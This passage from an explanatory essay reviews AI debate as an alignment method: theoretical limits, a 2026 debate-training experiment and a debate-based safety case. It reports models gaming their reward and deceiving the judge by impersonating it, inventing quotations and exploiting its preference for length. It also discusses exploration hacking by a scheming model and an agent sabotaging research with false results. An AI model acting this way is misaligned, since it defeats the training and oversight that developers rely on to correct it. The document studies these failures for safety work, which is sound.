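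They also prove that the judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. For any d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is at least on the order of 1,000. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the number of mistakes can stay close to k. These are existence results, so they don't establish how often real debates are this fragile, but they do show that the theorem about optimal play can't guarantee successful learning.

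The largest training experiment described here gives reasons for both encouragement and caution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The same model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right and was not trained during the experiment. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

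In a comparison run without Bob, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The gain at the peak was small, but more importantly, accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of declining. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability would be valuable.

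Bob did not become honest. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but he earned his reward by convincing the judge that Alice was wrong, and by late in training he rarely conceded. In early tests with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

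This is direct evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the answer changed with a word limit. Further experiments show that the result also depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and kept its responses under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply helped this weaker judge, but the researchers saw no advantage with the standard judge.

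Other training results vary. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and co-authors in which debate made a model better at mathematics, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They suggest that the outcome differed partly because that model had already mastered most of its easier problems. Carro and colleagues report that Arnesen and co-authors improved a judge's accuracy by training debaters against each other. Gould and co-authors imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. Adding a critic helped, but optimising it further did little.

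The theorem gets its power from long debates that narrow a huge argument down to one step, and none of these training experiments tests such debates. Kenton and colleagues' debates had two or three turns. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, although they didn't train their debaters. Training on arguments that need twenty rounds of narrowing would test whether debaters can find deeply hidden flaws and whether they learn to hide their own.

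### A safety case with its gaps marked

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else developers would need to show. All four authors were affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

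The case rests on four claims.

| Claim | What theory can contribute | What developers still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play one | That training finds it, and that the model hasn't avoided trying better strategies |
| In that equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | A proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | That exhaustive debate finds the truth, that small changes in probabilities rarely matter, and that human judgements have little systematic error |
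| The error rate stays low in use | A bound on losses if training continues | That retraining is frequent enough and set up correctly |
| The setting can tolerate that error rate | A definition of "low stakes" | That the remaining errors couldn't cause unacceptable harm, even if the system coordinated them |

For the first claim, the main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce them. A schemer could do this to protect its goal. It could look like successful training, because the reward stops rising in both cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, such as holding Alice fixed and training Bob further to see whether her reward falls, but they say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

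Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check by pitting versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. After about 40% of training, the win rates were fairly stable. This suggests that both players had stopped improving, but they could have settled on strategies that were better only than similar ones. A safety case needs evidence that there is no much better strategy, even among those the model has avoided trying.

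Buhl and colleagues leave some evidence boxes in their diagrams blank, including the one for stability. They don't think developers can currently make a strong case from the sketch. Even a complete version would cover only settings where a few errors do limited damage, because continued training corrects errors only after they happen. If one wrong answer could cause a disaster, developers would also need assurance that the model won't behave differently when the stakes are highest.
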